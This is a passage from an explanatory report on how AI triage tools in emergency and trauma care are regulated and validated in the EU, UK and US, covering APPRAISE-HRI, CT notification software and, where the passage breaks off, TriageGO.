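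Hospitals must also follow the system's instructions, monitor how it works and assign trained staff to oversee it. Public hospitals using a triage system under Annex III must assess its effects on people's fundamental rights before first use. Neither law sets a minimum sensitivity or generally requires a randomized trial of patient outcomes.

### Adopted law and its dates

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament approved the postponement by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Omnibus became law on July 27, 2026, and sets these dates:

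| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| August 1, 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on complying with both laws |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which overlapping duties it will limit |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties start for Annex III uses, including triage |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in Annex I products, including medical devices |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, even if already on the market |

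A triage tool that is also a medical device falls under two of these rows. The Omnibus specifies which assessment procedure such a tool follows, but not which start date applies. The cautious reading is December 2, 2027, because the tool is a triage system under Annex III even though it is also a medical device.

A maker that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This gives makers an incentive to leave a model unchanged, which is awkward for software that needs retraining. The 2030 deadline limits this concession for tools intended for public authorities, which may include many public hospitals.

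The Omnibus also lets makers use the AI Act's procedure for testing AI medical devices in real conditions before they go on sale, although they must still follow the MDR's rules on clinical investigations.

The delay happened because the supporting system wasn't ready. Makers can show compliance by following harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that the EU has formally recognised. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the others. A company designing a triage tool today therefore knows that its data must be representative but has no official standard for demonstrating this.

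### The proposed reform of device law

The MDR may change before the AI Act's duties begin. On December 16, 2025, the Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would simplify the device rules and put some software in a lower risk class. It would also move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, so the requirements have to come through the product's own law.

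This is still a proposal. EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report* reports that in June 2026 the member states needed more work to agree on a common position. Parliament's health committee voted on December 3 for a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Until Parliament and the member states agree on a final law, medical devices stay in Section A and the dates above apply.

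Even if the move goes ahead, it could remain unclear whether triage tools are exempt. The AI Act largely exempts Section B products that are high-risk through the product route, but a triage device is also high-risk through Annex III. The wording of the exemption suggests that it would cover the device anyway. A regulator could argue the opposite, since Annex III lists triage regardless of which product law applies. It would be better for legislators to settle the point than to leave it to a court.

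### Is this double regulation?

MedTech Europe, the device industry's trade association, argues in its *AI Digital Health Newsletter* for writing the AI requirements into device law so that companies don't face overlapping obligations. Parliament agreed, and voted in March 2026 to move medical devices to Section B. The member states insisted on keeping both sets of duties, and the May compromise moved only machinery to Section B. MedTech Europe responded in *MedTech Monthly* (2026) that it would now press its case in the reform of device law.

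Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly allowed more time to comply.

In the Omnibus, legislators defend the extra duties by arguing that AI has risks of its own, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency. They say the AI Act complements product law without duplicating it. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned on December 3 that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks and MedTech Europe's members pay for them, so neither group is neutral.

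The industry is right about much of the paperwork. Legislators partly conceded this in the Omnibus, which lets the Commission limit AI Act duties where device law already gives equal or better protection. The objection is weaker for logging and training-data bias, where the MDR has no equally specific rules. Moving those duties into device law need not weaken them. When legislators moved machinery to Section B, they required the Commission to add matching AI requirements to machinery law by August 2028. An equally firm requirement and deadline for medical devices would matter more to patients than which law contains the duties.

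### The MHRA and permission to sell in the UK

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) registers medical devices, investigates safety problems and can take unsafe devices off the market. Approved bodies, the British counterpart of notified bodies, assess most devices above the lowest risk class before sale. Great Britain also accepts devices with the EU's CE mark, and Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

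The British rules date from 2002 and are based on older EU directives that had no Rule 11. Some software that would be in class IIa or higher in the EU can therefore be in class I in Great Britain, and makers of class I software declare compliance themselves. The MHRA has said it intends to tighten the classification of software. Since June 2025, stricter rules on monitoring after sale have required makers to collect safety data actively and report serious incidents sooner.

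### NICE and AI fracture detection

Separately from the decision to allow a product to be sold, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether it offers enough benefit to justify its cost to the National Health Service (NHS). For promising products with limited evidence, NICE can carry out an early value assessment, which allows use while hospitals and companies collect the missing data.

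In *Artificial intelligence technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays in urgent care* (January 2025), NICE allowed the NHS to use four products: BoneView, RBfracture, Rayvolve and TechCare Alert. In urgent care, an emergency doctor or nurse often reads an X-ray first, and a radiologist may not report on it until later. NICE estimates that 3% to 10% of fractures are missed or diagnosed late. A health professional still has to review every image when the software is used. The products also need regulatory approval and must pass NHS England's checks, including those on data protection and clinical safety.

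NICE concluded that the software may help clinicians find more fractures without increasing the risk of wrong diagnoses. In one study of BoneView, *Improving Radiographic Fracture Recognition Performance and Efficiency Using Artificial Intelligence* (Guermazi, Tannoury and colleagues, 2022), 24 clinicians read 480 X-ray examinations with and without the software. With it, sensitivity rose from 64.8% to 75.2% and specificity from 90.6% to 95.6%, so clinicians found more fractures with fewer false alarms.

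Radiologists in the American study gained no accuracy from the brain-bleed software. The fracture study may have had a different result because it included clinicians who don't specialize in reading scans and have more room to improve. But readers in a study are not working in a crowded department, and they know that someone is measuring their accuracy. In practice, a radiologist's later report would also catch some of the fractures that the first reader missed. The software would give those patients an earlier diagnosis, which is worth less than finding a fracture that everyone would have missed.

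The further data NICE required address this gap. Companies and hospitals must measure accuracy in NHS urgent care, including in groups for whom the software might work less well. They must also record what happens after the first reading, such as how many patients the hospital calls back once a radiologist has reviewed the X-ray and how many go to a fracture clinic unnecessarily. Companies must confirm each year that the work is on track, and NICE can withdraw its recommendation if it isn't. At the end of the period, NICE will use the results to decide whether the NHS should adopt the products routinely.

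## APPRAISE-HRI: a bleeding-risk score cleared for trauma triage

APPRAISE-HRI is an Android app that estimates whether an injured soldier is bleeding dangerously, using only heart rate and blood pressure. The US Army developed it for medics who have more casualties than they can treat or evacuate at once. The app receives readings from a patient monitor by Bluetooth and every minute shows the risk as low (I), average (II) or high (III). Software that analyses continuous vital signs for an urgent decision is a medical device, so the Army needed FDA clearance, which it received on April 5, 2024.

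### From recordings to a formula

Lagasse (2024), in *Vital Signs*, traces the project to 2001, when Jaques Reifman, director of the Army institute that built the app, began to wonder whether monitor recordings could help with diagnosis. The team gathered data from helicopter services in Houston and Boston and from the emergency department of Massachusetts General Hospital. The Army's announcement of the clearance, *FDA clears first AI software for hemorrhage triage of combat casualties* (Lagasse, 2024), gives a total of about 2,000 patients for the three studies. The exact figures are 2,688 patients recorded and 1,029 excluded, which left 1,659 patients and 540 hours of usable data.

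Cleaning the recordings took far longer than training the model. The team wrote algorithms to discard unreliable readings, such as impossible jumps in heart rate during flight, and the app filters live data in the same way. The app then uses linear regression, a weighted sum, to combine heart rate with pulse pressure, the gap between systolic and diastolic blood pressure. Blood loss tends to raise heart rate and narrow pulse pressure. Two cutoffs divide the score into the three levels.

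Stallings, Laxminarayan and colleagues (2023), in *APPRAISE-HRI*, counted patients as bleeding if they had a documented bleeding injury and received at least one unit of red blood cells within 24 hours of admission. By that definition, 198 of the 1,659 patients were bleeding. The likelihood ratio for bleeding was 5.75 at level III, 1.00 at level II and 0.28 at level I.

*Automated Analysis of Vital Signs to Identify Patients with Substantial Bleeding* (Liu, Khitrov and colleagues, 2015) reports a silent prospective study of an earlier version, which ran on two Boston helicopters from February 2010 to December 2012. That version also used breathing rate, and it raised an alarm instead of giving a risk level. The researchers combined 209 Boston patients with 646 from older Houston recordings. The software flagged 26 of the 34 patients who later received nine or more units of red cells. The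 shock index, heart rate divided by systolic pressure, flagged 20, with almost the same specificity.

Most of that advantage came from the Houston patients, whose data the researchers had also used to train the model. In Boston, the software identified seven of the nine patients with the heaviest bleeding, and the shock index identified six. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the Boston group was too small for this comparison. The study is better evidence that the software can work in a real aircraft without help from the crew.

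### Validation on 5,895 patients

Before applying for clearance, the Army sent the FDA a pre-submission, and the FDA replied with 26 questions. Lagasse reports that these covered the choice of vital signs, the development of the model and the need to test it on data the team had never used. The Army then ran the finished algorithm on recordings from 5,895 trauma patients, made during transport to eight medical centres or in one emergency department. *APPRAISE Lands Publication in New England's Top Medical Journal* (2025), from the Army's medical research command (MRDC), reports that an independent statistician from Boston University analysed the blinded data and that the sample was double the required size.

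The clearance documents, which Innolitics reproduces, describe the study as both prospective and retrospective. In practice, the team applied the finished algorithm to old recordings. This is external validation but not a silent prospective study, and no medic used the app on these patients. The main analysis took the first level that the app gave each patient. The last two columns below show what each level means at two different starting risks:

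| Level | Bleeding | Not bleeding | Likelihood ratio | Risk if 9.2% are bleeding | Risk if 25% are bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (low) | 25 | 1,347 | 0.18 | 1.8% | 6% |
| II (average) | 257 | 3,631 | 0.70 | 6.6% | 19% |
| III (high) | 261 | 374 | 6.88 | 41% | 70% |

In the study, 543 of the 5,895 patients were bleeding, a risk of 9.2%, or odds of about 1 to 10. The app put 48% of bleeding patients at level III, compared with 7% of the others, which gives the likelihood ratio of 6.88. Multiplying the odds by 6.88 gives level III patients odds of about 7 to 10, or a 41% risk of bleeding.

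If a quarter of the casualties at an explosion are bleeding, the starting odds are 1 to 3, and a level III result raises them to 6.88 to 3, a 70% risk. Level I then means a risk of about 6%, nearly the same as level II in the study. A medic who had learned that "low" means less than 2% would underestimate the risk by a factor of three. This calculation assumes that the likelihood ratios stay the same here, which nobody has shown.

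Of 100 such casualties, the app would put about 17 at level III (12 of them bleeding), 63 at level II (12 bleeding) and 20 at level I (1 bleeding). If the first helicopters took only level III casualties, about half of the bleeding patients would have to wait.

If only level III counts as an alarm, the app has a sensitivity of 48% and a specificity of 93%. Including level II would raise sensitivity to 95%, but the app would then flag 77% of the patients in the study. The app is therefore most informative at levels I and III, but two-thirds of patients were at level II. The Army describes level II as equivalent to the average risk, but the 95% confidence interval for its likelihood ratio is 0.63 to 0.76, so a level II result slightly lowers the probability of bleeding, though not nearly enough to rule it out.

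### The predicate and the limits on use

The Army applied through the 510(k) route and received clearance after 190 days. The predicate device was Fifth Eye's Analytic for Hemodynamic Instability, which detects when a hospital patient's circulation is becoming unstable. The FDA granted Fifth Eye's De Novo request on March 1, 2021. Innolitics' *Analytic for Hemodynamic Instability (AHI)* describes the evidence as a retrospective analysis of data from 222 patients. Hackett's *FDA grants De Novo classification to Fifth Eye's continuous hemodynamic status monitoring* reports 96% sensitivity and 85% specificity.

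Fifth Eye's software analyses the electrical signal from a single heart-monitor lead, while the Army's uses heart rate and blood pressure. The two products also differ in their patients, outputs and settings. The Army argued that both supplement other monitoring of "blood (hemo-) related conditions", and the FDA accepted that they had the same intended use. That category is so broad that it could cover almost anything a cardiovascular monitor does.

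Besides showing equivalence, APPRAISE-HRI had to meet the special controls in the FDA's (2022) classification for this type of device. Like those for sepsis software, these controls require independent test data from representative patients, but no minimum accuracy and no trial of patient outcomes. The Army ran a usability study to show that users were unlikely to misread the output. Medics interpreted the levels correctly and said the app was easy to use, but the study did not test whether they made better decisions.

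The clearance allows only military health professionals to use the app, and only to screen US service members after an injury. The app works with one monitor, the ZOLL Propaq M, and the Army expects medics to be trained before they use it. The Army states that the app is "not intended to diagnose or direct treatment" but should inform decisions alongside other information. RegDataLab's *SAR* lists a separate FDA product code for the military version of this device type. A civilian ambulance service that adopted the app would be using it outside its clearance, even though the development data came from civilian services.

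In both Army articles, Lagasse credits the FDA with concluding that the app is "a useful tool" for distinguishing bleeding risk. That conclusion comes from the 510(k) summary, which the applicant writes, so it is the Army's own assessment. In its letter, the FDA says the app is substantially equivalent to its predicate.

### Has the FDA cleared an AI triage tool?

Yang and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no AI triage tool had received FDA clearance as a standalone device. APPRAISE-HRI appears to be a counterexample. It is intended to separate casualties who need immediate attention and emergency evacuation from those who may not be at risk of bleeding, which is triage in the ordinary sense. It is also a software product in its own right, although it needs readings from a monitor.

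The statement could still be true if "standalone" means that a medic can rely on the tool alone, since the Army must present the app as a supplement to other information. But very few diagnostic products would meet that definition. The Army calls the tool AI in the clearance documents and fit its formula to past patients' records, as the makers of more complex models do, though one could object that a weighted sum of two measurements is hardly AI. The passage in the review is about emergency medical services, so the statement may have been meant to cover only civilian ambulances. APPRAISE-HRI is consistent with that narrower claim, but the statement as written is misleading.

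### What counted as bleeding

The validation used trauma registries and medical records, including records of transfusions and bleeding injuries, to decide who had been bleeding. This definition is reasonable because a transfusion alone could have been unnecessary and an injury alone might have bled very little. But it still depends partly on doctors' decisions to give blood, which they often make because the patient's blood pressure is low. The app also detects low blood pressure, so some of its accuracy may come from predicting how doctors respond to it.

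The time window is also broad for an evacuation tool. In the development study, a patient who received one unit of blood 20 hours after admission counted the same as one who needed ten units immediately. Liu and colleagues looked at larger transfusions for this reason, but they caution that the amount of blood given also depends on how quickly surgeons stop the bleeding and on clinical judgment.

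The development study's definition requires the patient to survive long enough to receive blood in hospital, which is a more serious problem for military use. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Decision Support System Aims to Improve Battlefield Triage*, more than 90% of service members who die from uncontrolled bleeding do so before they reach a medical facility. Those are the people medics most need to identify. The 2015 study left out 33 patients who died before admission, because doctors often stopped treatment before giving a large transfusion.

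### From civilian patients to soldiers

The validation patients were aged 18 to 90 and came from nine sites across the United States, which suggests that most were civilians. The FDA accepted their data as adequate evidence for service members. That is defensible because the app relies on basic physiology and a study of comparable size in combat would be very hard to run. But the validation does not show how well the app works on the injuries that matter most in war.

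Explosions and gunshots cause most combat wounds, while most civilian trauma is blunt, as in car crashes and falls. About 90% of the injuries in the 2015 study were blunt. The Army reports that the validation results were consistent across age groups, injury types and sites, except that level III was less reliable at identifying bleeding in patients with penetrating injuries. It attributes this mainly to the small number of such patients. That may be right, but it means the evidence is weakest for the wounds medics will see most often.

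Soldiers are also younger than the average trauma patient, and young, fit people can keep their blood pressure up until they have lost a lot of blood. This might lead the app to underestimate their risk. But the earlier version was more likely to raise an alarm in younger patients, after the researchers adjusted for transfusion volume and other factors. Without a validation in soldiers, it's hard to say whether the app would underestimate or overestimate their risk.

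Reifman expects the app to be most useful when evacuation is delayed and medics have few supplies. But the main validation result is for the first reading, usually taken on the way to hospital. The Army analysed later readings as a secondary question, but a casualty who has spent a day in the field may have had fluids, painkillers and a tourniquet, all of which could affect the vital signs.

### Evidence that patients benefit

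There is no published evidence that APPRAISE-HRI has changed who gets evacuated or how many patients survive. In December 2025, MRDC described the role the app could play and the training the team had prepared for medics, but gave no results from the field. The Army had been looking for companies to license the app since its clearance, and two had expressed interest by April 2024.

The closest thing to a live trial is a study of a related system for hospital trauma teams. The system helps doctors and nurses keep track of a patient's condition and the treatments needed (Burns, 2023, *APPRAISE Study Team Seeks Feedback on New Clinical Trial for Trauma Patients*). The FDA has allowed researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital to use it without patients' prior consent, because people with life-threatening injuries often cannot give it. The study aims to enroll 20 patients and has no comparison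 group, according to the registry record in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *APPRAISE 2.0*. The researchers want to know whether the software runs reliably and whether its display distracts or confuses staff, and they will use the data to work out how large a trial of effectiveness would have to be. Tundra Space's *APPRAISE 2.0* lists December 2028 as the current study's completion date, so results from the larger trial are probably years away.

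Earlier warning could help. In the 2015 study, the alarm for the patients who bled most came a median of 20 minutes before arrival, enough time for a hospital to warm the room, thaw plasma and call a surgeon. But Liu and colleagues call the clinical benefits "speculative", because the crews never saw the alarms. A civilian trial could show the alarms to some crews and not others, then compare the time to transfusion or surgery. It would need many patients to detect a difference in deaths.

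### A transfusion model with far more data

A newer model draws on data from many more patients but is still a research project. AABB's *AI Model May Help Identify Trauma Patients Requiring Prehospital Transfusion* (2026) summarises the study, which an international team published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in January 2026. The researchers trained the model on registry records from more than 360,000 US patients and tested it on more than 54,000 in Austria, Canada, Germany, Ireland and Switzerland. It uses vital signs, the pattern and cause of injury, and whether the patient was taking drugs that prevent clotting. Ambulance crews usually have this information, but someone would have to enter whatever a monitor can't record.

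The AUC in the foreign patients was about 0.87, higher than for the shock index or even the first haemoglobin test in hospital. The counts for APPRAISE-HRI's three levels give an AUC of about 0.75. This comparison is unfair to APPRAISE-HRI, because grouping scores into three levels lowers the AUC, and the patients and outcomes were different. But the newer model has clearly been tested more rigorously outside the setting where it was developed, on about nine times as many patients and in five other countries.

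The Army's app got clearance with less data because it was a finished product, with a fixed formula and cutoffs, a specified monitor, a defined group of users, and tested software and display. The transfusion model's developers describe their work as development and validation, and AlphaGalileo's *Researchers validate AI tool that can predict which trauma patients need blood* reports that they want prospective trials of how clinicians use such tools and whether patients do better. More registry data would not answer those questions, because the records show only whom doctors chose to transfuse under local practice.

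## Software that flags urgent CT scans

Radiologists usually read emergency CT scans from a worklist, roughly in the order they arrive. Notification software analyses each scan within a few minutes. When it finds signs of a dangerous condition, it moves the scan up the list or sends an alert to a specialist's phone. A clinician still reads the whole scan and makes the diagnosis. The makers call this triage, although it can only help patients a doctor has already sent for a scan.

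### Viz.ai's stroke alert

The first product of this type was ContaCT, from Viz.ai. It looks for a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries, which causes a severe kind of stroke. Specialists can often pull the clot out through a catheter, but brain tissue dies while the patient waits. Normally a radiologist reads the scan and then phones the specialist. ContaCT alerts the specialist directly, while the radiologist still reads the scan as usual.

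The software works on CT angiograms, scans taken with an injected dye that makes blood vessels visible. It traces the large vessels and measures how far the dye extends along them. A clot stops the dye, so the software sends an alert if the filled length is under 60 mm. The specialist can preview a compressed image on the phone but still has to review the images on a clinical workstation, as the FDA noted when it announced its decision in 2018.

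Viz.ai had no predicate, so it took the De Novo route. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *ContaCT*, describes a retrospective study of 300 angiograms from two US sites. Neuroradiologists judged that about half showed a blockage. The software had a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 89.6%. Viz.ai could exclude scans with metal artefacts, missing slices or badly timed dye, so these figures apply to technically good scans. The even split also makes alerts look more reliable than they would be in practice. If one stroke scan in ten showed a blockage, about half of the alerts would be correct.

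Of the 300 radiology reports, 85 recorded when the radiologist had notified the specialist, and 44 of those were for blockages that the software also found. In these 44 cases, the radiologist notified the specialist an average of 58.7 minutes after the scan, compared with 7.3 minutes for the software. The software was faster in 42 of them. The FDA acknowledged that using only these cases might bias the result but judged the gap too large for bias to explain.

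That seems right for the alerts, but the comparison leaves out the blockages that the software missed, about one in eight, for which it would have saved no time. The comparison also covers only the time up to the alert. Viz.ai ran the software on old scans, so the study could not show how quickly a specialist would have responded or whether treatment would have started sooner.

### Why an alert needs less evidence

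The decision created a new device type, which the FDA added to its regulations in January 2020 as 21 CFR 892.2080. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) allows the software to notify clinicians that a time-sensitive scan is ready for review, but not to mark the original image, direct anyone to a location in it, or remove scans from the queue.

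The special controls require the maker to describe the algorithm, test it on enough patients from important subgroups, and show that it provides "effective triage". The order gives faster review by clinicians as an example of such evidence. The instructions must report the test results and situations where the software may fail. As with sepsis software, the FDA set no minimum accuracy and does not require a trial of patient outcomes.

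In 2018, the FDA reasoned that mistakes would do little harm. A false alert takes up a few minutes of the specialist's time. If the software misses a blockage, the radiologist finds it in the usual way, so the FDA saw "no risk compared to standard of care". Viz.ai did not run a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same images with and without the software, because ContaCT's only diagnostic output was the notification. According to Innolitics' *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD*, software that draws a box around a suspected abnormality does need a reader study, because the box can influence the diagnosis. The BoneView fracture study, which had 24 clinicians, was a reader study.

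This argument fits ContaCT well, because the alert goes to someone outside the radiology queue. It fits less well when the software reorders the radiologists' own worklist, because each scan moved forward delays the others. If the software missed an injury on one of those delayed scans, that patient is worse off than without the software. The FDA listed delays to other patients among the risks of this device type, and it relies on testing and labelling to control them. Makers of later software state that it does not deprioritize any scan, but this is true only in the sense that it never moves a scan down the list for looking normal.

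### From the brain to the abdomen

Once the device type existed, other companies could use the 510(k) route. Aidoc, an Israeli company, received clearance on January 7, 2026 for software that flags 11 findings on CT scans of the chest, abdomen or pelvis, including pelvic fractures and injuries to the spleen, liver and kidney. Aidoc advertises 14 findings because it also counts three that the FDA had cleared earlier.

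The predicate was Aidoc's software for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. In the FDA clearance documents, Aidoc argues that the intended use is the same because each of the new conditions is also time-sensitive. It developed both products by fine-tuning a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that a company can adapt to many narrower tasks. On March 26 the FDA cleared software for four more findings, again with the aortic dissection software as the legal comparison: pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse), fluid around the heart, large aortic aneurysms, and shoulder fractures or dislocations.

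a2z Radiology AI, a Boston company, went further from its predicate. Its first product, a2z-Unified-Triage, flags seven abdominal conditions, and the FDA cleared it in November 2025 by comparison with another company's software for trauma on head CT. Innolitics' *Analysis of K252366 a2z-Unified-Triage* (2025) defends this kind of comparison. A change of body part need not matter, it argues, if the safety questions are the same and the maker answers them with new performance tests. Innolitics sells help with FDA applications and recommends this route to its readers, but the point about accuracy is sound. a2z had to test each of the seven findings, and it could not borrow the head software's results.

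The later products inherit the assumption that an earlier alert is useful. Viz.ai compared its alert with the radiologist's phone call. Aidoc compared its new software, which took an average of 45 seconds to send a notification, with its predicate, which took 10.7 seconds, and concluded that clinicians "may have the same benefit". Neither number measures how long the patient would have waited without the alert.

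The alerts have also become more informative. Aidoc's software names each suspected finding and shows an unmarked preview of a relevant slice. A radiologist who learns of a suspected kidney injury and sees the slice before opening the scan may read it differently. Innolitics argues, plausibly, that triage tools are less likely to bias the reader than marked images are, but Aidoc's clearance summary for the 11 findings describes no reader study that would test this.

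### Published accuracy

These are the main published figures for trauma, along with those for the two earlier products and two of a2z's abdominal findings. The results for aortic dissection and the shoulder come from Innolitics. All the studies were retrospective.

| Maker and finding | Scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viz.ai: blocked brain artery | 300 | 87.8% | 89.6% |
| Aidoc: aortic dissection | 509 | 92.7% | 92.8% |
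| Aidoc: spleen injury | 280 | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| Aidoc: liver injury | 280 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Aidoc: kidney injury | 280 | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Aidoc: pelvic fracture | 280 | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| Aidoc: shoulder fracture or dislocation | 280 | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| a2z: free air in the abdomen | 675 | 89.3% | 88.6% |
| a2z: small bowel obstruction | 675 | 88.9% | 98.1% |

Aidoc's test scans for the 11 findings came from six US sites, and three senior radiologists decided what each scan showed. The company used many scans for more than one finding, so the 11 tests contain 1,769 different scans. All of them came from a different period or a different hospital than the training scans, which makes this external validation in at least the weaker sense. Innolitics' *a2z-Unified-Triage* reports that a2z's 675 scans came from 643 patients at 12 sites.

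The special controls set no minimum accuracy, but makers have settled on one by copying their predicates. According to Innolitics, they usually aim for a sensitivity and specificity above 80% or an AUC above 0.95, depending on the type of finding. The FDA's clearance of a2z's first product included a predetermined change control plan, which lets a2z retrain the model and refine its processing of scans. The plan doesn't let a2z add findings, so the company needed new clearances to do that.

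It received two more in 2026. The September clearance, for a2z-Abdo-Triage, covers ten findings, including traumatic injuries of the kidney, liver and spleen and blood in the abdominal cavity, according to Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology AI Expands Abdomen-Pelvis CT Triage Portfolio* (2026). The November clearance, for a2z-Omni-Triage, covers nine, including pneumothorax, bowel perforation and pelvic fractures. Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology Receives FDA Approval of a2z-Omni-Triage* (2026) puts the total across the three products at 26 findings. The software analyses scans of the abdomen and pelvis, which may show only the lower part of the lungs, so it can't flag a pneumothorax outside the scanned area.

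Each finding had its own performance test, but the trade press reports on the 2026 clearances list the findings without sensitivity or specificity (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Software for 10 Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*; Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*). The company's own study of an earlier model, *a2z-1 for Multi-Disease Detection in Abdomen-Pelvis CT* (Rajpurkar, Acosta and colleagues, 2024), found an average AUC of 0.931 across 21 conditions. That is below the usual 0.95 target, but it is weak evidence of how newer software performs, because the newer software defines each finding differently.

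### How many flags would be correct

Aidoc tells hospitals that when a scan jumps to the top of the list, "it most likely belongs there". This was true in its own spleen test, where half of the 280 scans showed an injury and 139 of the 141 flags (99%) were correct. But if a hospital ran 10,000 scans through the software and 100 of them showed a spleen injury, the software would raise 99 correct flags and about 139 false ones, so 42% would be correct. That is still a good result for such a rare injury, and the flags would be worth a radiologist's time.

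a2z's test set gives a somewhat more realistic picture, because each condition was present in only 11% to 17% of the scans. For free air, a sign of a perforated bowel, the software at its balanced setting raised about 100 correct flags and 64 false ones.

Checking for more findings also produces more false alarms. In Aidoc's test, the false alarm rate for a single finding ranged from 0.7% to 4.3%. If the errors were independent, about 24% of scans with none of the 11 conditions would get at least one false flag. The true share is probably lower, because one confusing scan can trigger several flags. The published results cover each finding separately, although a radiologist has to deal with the flags for all of them together.

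Aidoc also tested four alternative thresholds for each finding. For pelvic fractures, the results ranged from 98.6% sensitivity with 87.6% specificity to 91.6% sensitivity with 99.3% specificity.

### What happened in hospitals

The best early evidence from clinical use concerns stroke. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez et al., 2023) reports a randomized trial at four stroke centres in the Houston area. All four began without the software, then switched it on in random order during 2021 and early 2022. The analysis covered 243 patients who had a clot removed, 140 before the switch and 103 after.

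With the software, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). The median before the switch was 100 minutes. The reduction was only about a fifth of the 51 minutes by which the alert came before the phone call in Viz.ai's study, probably because staff still have to assemble the team, prepare the room and move the patient. At a specialist centre, a stroke doctor may also have looked at the scan before the radiologist calls. The hospitals got a group messaging system along with the alerts, so the trial could not separate their effects. Because more of the later patients had the software, other changes over those 14 months may also explain some of the improvement.

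Patients were not clearly more likely to recover their independence. The odds ratio was 1.3, with a confidence interval of 0.42 to 4.0, which is compatible with considerable harm or a very large benefit. The FDA's 2018 summary cites an estimate that each minute saved before treatment gives stroke patients an average of 4.2 more days of healthy life. At that rate, saving 11 minutes would add about 47 days, a worthwhile gain but far too small for a trial of 243 people to detect. The review of FDA-authorized AI devices found that even trials of this size are rare for radiology software.

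The results were worse for bleeding in the brain. In the US study of 9,954 head scans, the software did not speed up reports on scans with bleeding. Poor accuracy is not an obvious explanation, because Yang and colleagues cite accuracies of 93.0% to 96.6% for commercial brain-bleed software in emergency use.

An accurate flag can fail to save time. Doctors who suspect a brain bleed mark the request as urgent, so radiologists may already open those scans first. A flag shortens only the wait before someone opens the scan, while the time to a finished report also includes reading, dictation and signing off. The wait will not get shorter if radiologists ignore the flags, or see so many false ones that they stop responding.

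The study's timing result does not rule out a benefit to patients. According to Viz.ai's application, a radiologist who sees an urgent finding normally phones the treating doctor before finishing the report, so a flag could lead to an earlier call without changing the report time. But a hospital that bought the software to get faster reports would not have got them.

### The case for flags when queues are long

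The software's makers argue that it helps busy departments. According to AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures new FDA clearance for CT triage system*, emergency scans are typically read first-in, first-out, and Aidoc designed its software to relieve backlogs. Michael Moritz, a2z's chief medical information officer, says that on long worklists "even a CT ordered as routine can turn out to need urgent attention". Yang and colleagues also describe interpreting trauma CT as a bottleneck that can delay reports.

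A flag saves more time when the queue is longer. Suppose one radiologist reads scans in order and takes ten minutes for each. If one scan is ahead of a bleeding patient's, a flag saves that patient ten minutes. If 12 are ahead, it saves two hours, and the 45 seconds the software takes hardly matter. Each of the other 12 patients then waits ten minutes longer, so total waiting time is unchanged. The flag is still beneficial because two hours matter more to a bleeding patient than ten minutes do to each of the others. A false flag causes the same delays without helping anyone.

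This suggests that undertriaged patients have the most to gain. When a trauma team rushes someone from a car crash to the scanner, a doctor will usually look at the images immediately, with or without a flag. An older person who fell two days ago and now has vague abdominal pain may get a routine scan that goes to the end of a long reading list. If that scan shows a torn spleen, a flag could make a large difference.

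So far this is more a plausible argument than a finding. In *FDA Clears CT-Based AI Triage Platform from Aidoc* (Hall, 2026), a medical director at the US hospital group WellSpan Health says the software can speed up diagnosis and ultimately improve outcomes, but the article gives no results from patients. Average report times, like those in the brain-bleed study, could hide a benefit that occurs only on the busiest shifts. A better test would randomize shifts or hospitals, record queue length, and measure time to treatment for patients whose scans were not ordered as urgent. It would also have to measure delays for everyone else, including injured patients whom the software failed to flag.

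## AI advice for nurses at emergency department triage

Most patients see a triage nurse before any doctor orders a scan. In US emergency departments, the nurse usually assigns one of five levels on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), from 1 for someone who needs lifesaving treatment immediately to 5 for someone who can safely wait. Nurses assign so many patients to level 3 that the index does little to sort them by urgency. According to Beckman Coulter's white paper *TriageGO System Helps Johns Hopkins ED* (2023), US hospitals put 55% to 70% of patients in level 3, compared with the 30% to 40% expected in the index's handbook.

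TriageGO is software meant to divide that middle group. Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed it, and one of them, Scott Levin, co-founded a company around it in 2017 (Johns Hopkins Medicine, *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department*). The industrial group Danaher bought the company in late 2022 and has sold the software through two subsidiaries, first Beckman Coulter and now Radiometer.

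### From arrival data to a suggested level

Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe how the tool works. It takes the patient's age, sex, main complaint, existing medical problems and means of arrival, along with heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen, temperature and systolic blood pressure. A model fitted to each hospital's data then estimates the probability of three outcomes:

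- critical care, meaning death in hospital or admission to intensive care
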